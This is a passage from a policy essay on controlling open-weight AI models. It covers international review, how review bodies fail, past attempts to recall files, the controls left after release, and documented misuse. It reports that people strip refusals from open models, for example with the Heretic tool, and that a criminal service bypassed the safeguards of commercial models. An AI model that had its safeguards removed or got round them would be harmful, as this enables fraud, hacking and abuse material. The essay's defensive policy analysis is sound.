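- A way to check. American and British testers examined Kimi K3 through Moonshot's own service. Retraining a model usually requires the weights, which no company will want to hand to a rival government. National institutes could instead each retrain their own country's models, using an agreed method and letting foreign observers watch.
- A reason to comply. MacCarthy suggests making access to the American market depend on passing the review, for open and closed models alike.
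- A way to bring in new producers, because one capable developer in a third country could undo the whole arrangement.

The American and Chinese governments were due to start talks on AI safety in September 2026. But in July, American officials accused Moonshot of stealing technology through distillation and threatened sanctions. Chinese negotiators could reasonably suspect that a safety limit on open weights was meant to protect American companies from cheap competition. A limit on one dangerous skill would be easier to defend against that suspicion than a limit on general ability.

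China has also founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 member countries. It mainly offers access to models, so deciding which models developers should withhold would be a very different job for it.

### How a review body fails

A review body can be captured and serve a company or a political interest instead of the public. The clearest sign is treating equally dangerous models differently without giving a technical reason. By that standard, the American review's exclusion of open weights looks suspicious. Uren also reports pressure from the other side, citing a source close to the administration who said that leading AI labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open weights every few months.

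Politics can also distort a review. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that the June order had no published criteria and applied to a company already in a legal fight with the administration over the military use of its models. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence that the order was not motivated by a grudge, but published criteria would have made the motive much easier to judge.

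The signs that a review process is too slow are missed deadlines and growing exemptions. A 30-day review fits within the lag of a few months between closed and open-weight models, but a six-month review would amount to a veto, whatever the reviewers concluded. A deadline helps only if the law also specifies what happens when the agency misses it. If a missed deadline counts as approval, a developer can wait out an understaffed agency, and if it counts as refusal, the agency can block a release without giving a reason. For weights that could do irreparable harm, a short extension that a court can review is probably the best compromise.

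When developers consult a body too late, its findings come after the release date and no developer ever changes a model or delays a release because of them, though its thorough assessments can make it look busy and careful. The outside testing of Moonshot's last two models came close to this. Results came out four days before the release of Kimi K3's weights and about a month after the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's.

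## Sixth step: acting after the weights are out

If AISI's assessment of Kimi K3.1 Pro had been alarming, Moonshot could not have switched the model off, because it had already released the weights. But developers, hosting sites and governments can still make a published model harder to get or less useful to criminals. Earlier attempts to withdraw files from the internet give some idea of how much this achieves.

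### Attempts to recall a file

Film studios encrypt DVDs so that only licensed players can show them. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online extracted the keys from a licensed player. Johansen then wrote DeCSS, a program that decrypts a film and copies it to a hard drive. Within months hundreds of websites had posted it. The studios wrote to many of these sites demanding that they remove it, but some refused.

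In January 2000 the studios sued Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, and a judge ordered him to take the program down. He did, but he linked to other sites that had it and urged more people to post it. The judge then banned the links too. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld both bans in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001).

DeCSS stayed online, and other free programs that could decrypt DVDs soon appeared. The law worked better against companies. A federal court in California stopped 321 Studios from selling DVD-copying software in 2004, and RealNetworks in 2009. These rulings kept copying out of ordinary commercial products, but it is unclear whether fewer people copied DVDs, because nobody could count those who used the free programs.

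In May 2013 a group called Defense Distributed published files for 3D-printing a gun, which people downloaded about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department, citing arms-export rules, then told the group to remove them. Its founder, Cody Wilson, complied, but told Popular Science (2013) that after so many downloads, "we win". Copies remained on file-sharing sites, including the Pirate Bay, which said it had never removed anything under outside pressure, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

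*3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited* suggests that the State Department's letter may have slowed downloads from Wilson's group for a while, but that the publicity inspired imitators. In 2018 the government agreed to let Wilson publish again. Fortune (2018) reports that when a judge in Seattle blocked him, activists posted the files on another site. Nobody knows how many people who downloaded the files printed a gun, so this case also doesn't show whether casual use fell.

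The closest precedent for model weights is GPT-4chan. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a YouTube channel, released a language model that he had fine-tuned on posts from a 4chan board full of racist abuse. His bots had already used it to write more than 30,000 posts there. Hugging Face at first allowed downloads but stopped people from trying the model on its website. Its chief executive explained the decision in *Decision to Post*, a discussion opened by KCramer. After further complaints, the company restricted downloads and then blocked them.

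By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, according to The Gradient. The Internet Archive's entry, *GPT-4chan Model* (Kilcher, 2022), dates its copy to June 7, four days after Kilcher's video. The manual for text-generation-webui, a popular chat program, later included a page, *GPT-4chan*, that listed where to find copies and which missing files to add. This extra work is enough to put off people who are merely curious, but not those who want the model.

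Casual interest seems to have been low afterwards. In *GPT4chan Series Release*, v2ray, a user who released similar models in 2025, wrote that nobody had made a serious successor for a long time. The page for the larger model, v2ray's *GPT4chan 24B*, listed 235 downloads in a month for the main version. But those models left out the notorious board, and the original may have been a novelty that people tired of.

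Announcing a removal in advance makes it less effective. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced that it would ban models of real people, and gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models. Users organised on Discord to save them and upload them to Hugging Face, where 404 Media found about 5,000 that imitated real people without their consent. A host that considers a model dangerous should remove it before announcing the removal, and warn other hosts privately.

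### What anyone can still control

Published weights leave six main points of control, which affect different people:

| Control | Whom it affects most | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting sites | Casual users and app developers | Moderate: convenience strongly influences which models people use |
| Licences | Large companies | Weak against criminals |
| Hardware | People who want to run the largest models themselves | Good for now, but compression weakens it |
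| Fingerprints | Hosts and investigators | Early, and a skilled user can remove them |
| DNA-order screening | People who must buy DNA to make a pathogen | Good in software tests, unproven against real attackers |
| Patching | Attackers who use known flaws | Strong once users install the patch |

**Hosting sites.** People regularly modify open-weight models so that they no longer refuse requests, then share the results. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 such models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies. Deleting a modified model leaves its copies online. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, which suggests that a host could remove many of them quickly. One of those accounts and its models have since disappeared from the site, but 10a Labs reports that further copies remain elsewhere.

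Modified models have also become much easier to make. In late 2025 a programmer released Heretic, a tool that removes a model's refusals with a single command. People published about 89 newly modified models a month before the release and about 338 a month afterwards. As long as the official weights stay online, anyone with suitable hardware can replace a deleted copy.

Hosts have more influence over which models are convenient. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended models without safeguards. Developers were creating about 30 a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began before Heretic, around the time Ollama, which installs models with one command, matured. About 30% of the applications use Dolphin, a family of modified models, mainly because Ollama offers it by default. If a service like Ollama dropped a dangerous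 model or made a safer version the default, many developers would probably use something else.

So far, hosts have done little of this. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 models without safeguards on Hugging Face and found that the site had flagged 16.5% of them. The flag is a content warning, and people can still download the model.

Many licences don't restrict harmful use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the 500 models it examined had permissive licences. The most common, Apache 2.0, gives users such broad rights that a developer can't effectively add limits on use. Some newer licences forbid harmful uses, but courts have hardly tested them. One expert interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) warned that they can create a "false sense of security".

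Licences do little to stop criminals, but they can bind companies that have something to lose. GLM-5.3's licence, for example, binds the largest cloud companies. According to LocalAI's *model gallery list*, a business that sells access to one of Alibaba's Qwen models needs separate permission. A developer could use such terms to require commercial hosts to keep records, report abuse and withdraw a model on request.

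Governments could also make commercial distributors of models liable for harms the distributors could have foreseen, as *The Open Weight Paradox* proposes. Tse and colleagues note that nobody has yet settled who is responsible when someone modifies a model and causes harm with it.

**Hardware.** Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, so holding them in memory takes at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few individuals own that much hardware, but they can rent it. If each chip cost $3 an hour, 18 would cost about $1,300 a day, which a criminal group could easily afford. But renting leaves the cloud company with a record of the customer.

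Compression lowers the barrier by storing each parameter less precisely, usually at some loss of quality. A model with 125 billion parameters takes up 250 gigabytes at the common 16 bits each. LocalAI lists a compressed version of a Qwen model of that size at about 69 gigabytes, small enough for an expensive desktop computer. Kimi K3 can't be compressed as much, because its file already uses only about four bits per parameter. Even at half its current size, it would need nine of the chips.

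For now, hardware mostly limits amateurs to weaker models. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop or a home graphics card. But small models are improving, so in a few years a laptop may be enough for an ability that now requires a rack of chips. Researchers also warned in January that criminals can hijack other people's computers that already run open models, according to MEXC's *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* (2026).

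*The Open Weight Paradox* argues that governments should control hardware instead of files, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can check. It warns that such controls could become tools of censorship, and proposes that several countries must agree before anyone activates them. Khawam thinks export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Neither approach would do much about a model that already runs on a laptop.

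A developer can fingerprint a model by training it to give an odd, fixed answer to a secret prompt. If a modified model gives the same answer, it probably descends from the original. Other methods compare the two models' weights, or add a hidden statistical pattern to the text a model writes. Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat these methods with some effort, but that the methods still make anonymous misuse harder.

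A fingerprint can help a host find renamed copies, or an investigator identify the model on a seized computer. It doesn't reveal who used the model. It also helps little when investigators have only the result of an attack, such as a stolen database, because they have no model to test.

**DNA-order screening.** Someone who wants to build a virus from scratch usually has to order DNA. Screening these orders works equally well whether the customer used an open model, a closed one or a textbook, so it is one of the few controls that a release doesn't weaken. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call for stricter screening for this reason.

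The patches from Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues made screening software better at catching AI-redesigned proteins, but their tests don't show how many real attackers the software would stop. An attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen orders, and someone who already has a sample of the pathogen may not need to order anything. A model developer can pay for better screening software, but only governments can require every supplier to use it.

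**Patching.** Software patches also work whichever model an attacker uses. Once the weights are public, defenders can run the same model as attackers and start by fixing the flaws it finds most easily, which attackers will probably find too. The developer can help by publishing the settings that work best for finding flaws, if attackers are likely to work them out anyway. Patching still has limited effect because many organisations take months to install patches.

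### Misuse of open-weight models so far

The clearest documented misuse of open-weight models is the production of AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Hosts can remove models made for this purpose, and police can prosecute people who make or share the images, but neither DNA screening nor patching helps.

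For hacking, there are many tools but few confirmed attacks. 10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. One GitHub user offered both a hacking assistant and a malware generator built on a Dolphin model. 10a Labs could trace these tools because their public descriptions include the model's name. However, an AI model sorted the applications and no person checked a sample, so the 25% is a rough figure. It also counts programs, not how often anyone used them to do harm.

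In the best-documented attack, agents running on a cheap open-weight model targeted print-management software. In June 2026, Risky Biz judged in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models were speeding up expert attackers but could not yet run a whole campaign on their own. The lone hacker in its example used closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

Criminals' own accounts of how they use AI are unreliable. Google found that Xanthorox, a criminal service that claimed to have its own model, relied on commercial models whose safeguards its operators had bypassed. Flashpoint, a security company that monitors criminal forums, reports that criminals now have easy access to open-source AI. It collected more than 22 million posts about using AI for crime in the first half of 2026, but posts can be boasts, advertisements or repeats.

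Much misuse of open weights would go undetected. Anthropic (2026) could describe hacking, fraud and other operations from December 2025 to August 2026 because it found them on its own servers. Nobody has comparable records for a model running on a private computer. A phishing email or a piece of malware rarely shows which model wrote it, and a careful attacker won't publicize the model on GitHub.

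Counts of known cases are therefore a poor way to compare open and closed models. Suppose criminals misuse each kind 1,000 times, and investigators detect 10% of the cases involving closed models but only 1% of those involving open ones. The public record would contain 100 cases involving closed models and 10 involving open ones, so closed models would look ten times as dangerous.

### What to prepare before release

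Some measures are useful only if the developer prepares them before release. A fingerprint has to be in the weights before anyone downloads them. Licence terms also have to be settled by then, because people who already have a copy under a permissive licence can keep using it on those terms.

A developer also needs a baseline of current misuse to tell whether its release changed anything. 10a Labs could see the effect of Heretic because it had monthly counts for the previous 22 months. For a model good at hacking, the developer could record how many organisations attackers break into each month with known AI help, and how soon they exploit new flaws. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for abuse of similar hosted models as an indirect sign of what people do with downloaded ones. Moonshot could have collected such data during the twelve days when Kimi K3.1 Pro ran only on its servers. Even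 a good baseline can't prove that the release caused a later rise in misuse, since other models and tools appear all the time.

Security companies, hosts and victims need a channel for reporting misuse, staffed by people who can test a suspicious model for the fingerprint. The developer should agree with the main hosts in advance on who may request a removal and how quickly the hosts will act. If it waits until after an attack to negotiate, people will have time to make more copies.

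Finally, the developer should say publicly what finding would stop its next release, since it can still change that decision. For example, it could promise to withhold the next model's weights if outside testers retrain the current model past a stated danger threshold, or if investigators confirm that the current model enabled an attack that earlier open models could not have enabled. The first condition matters because it doesn't depend on detecting attacks. If investigators detect one attack in twenty and the developer waits for ten confirmed cases, about 200 attacks would occur before it acted.
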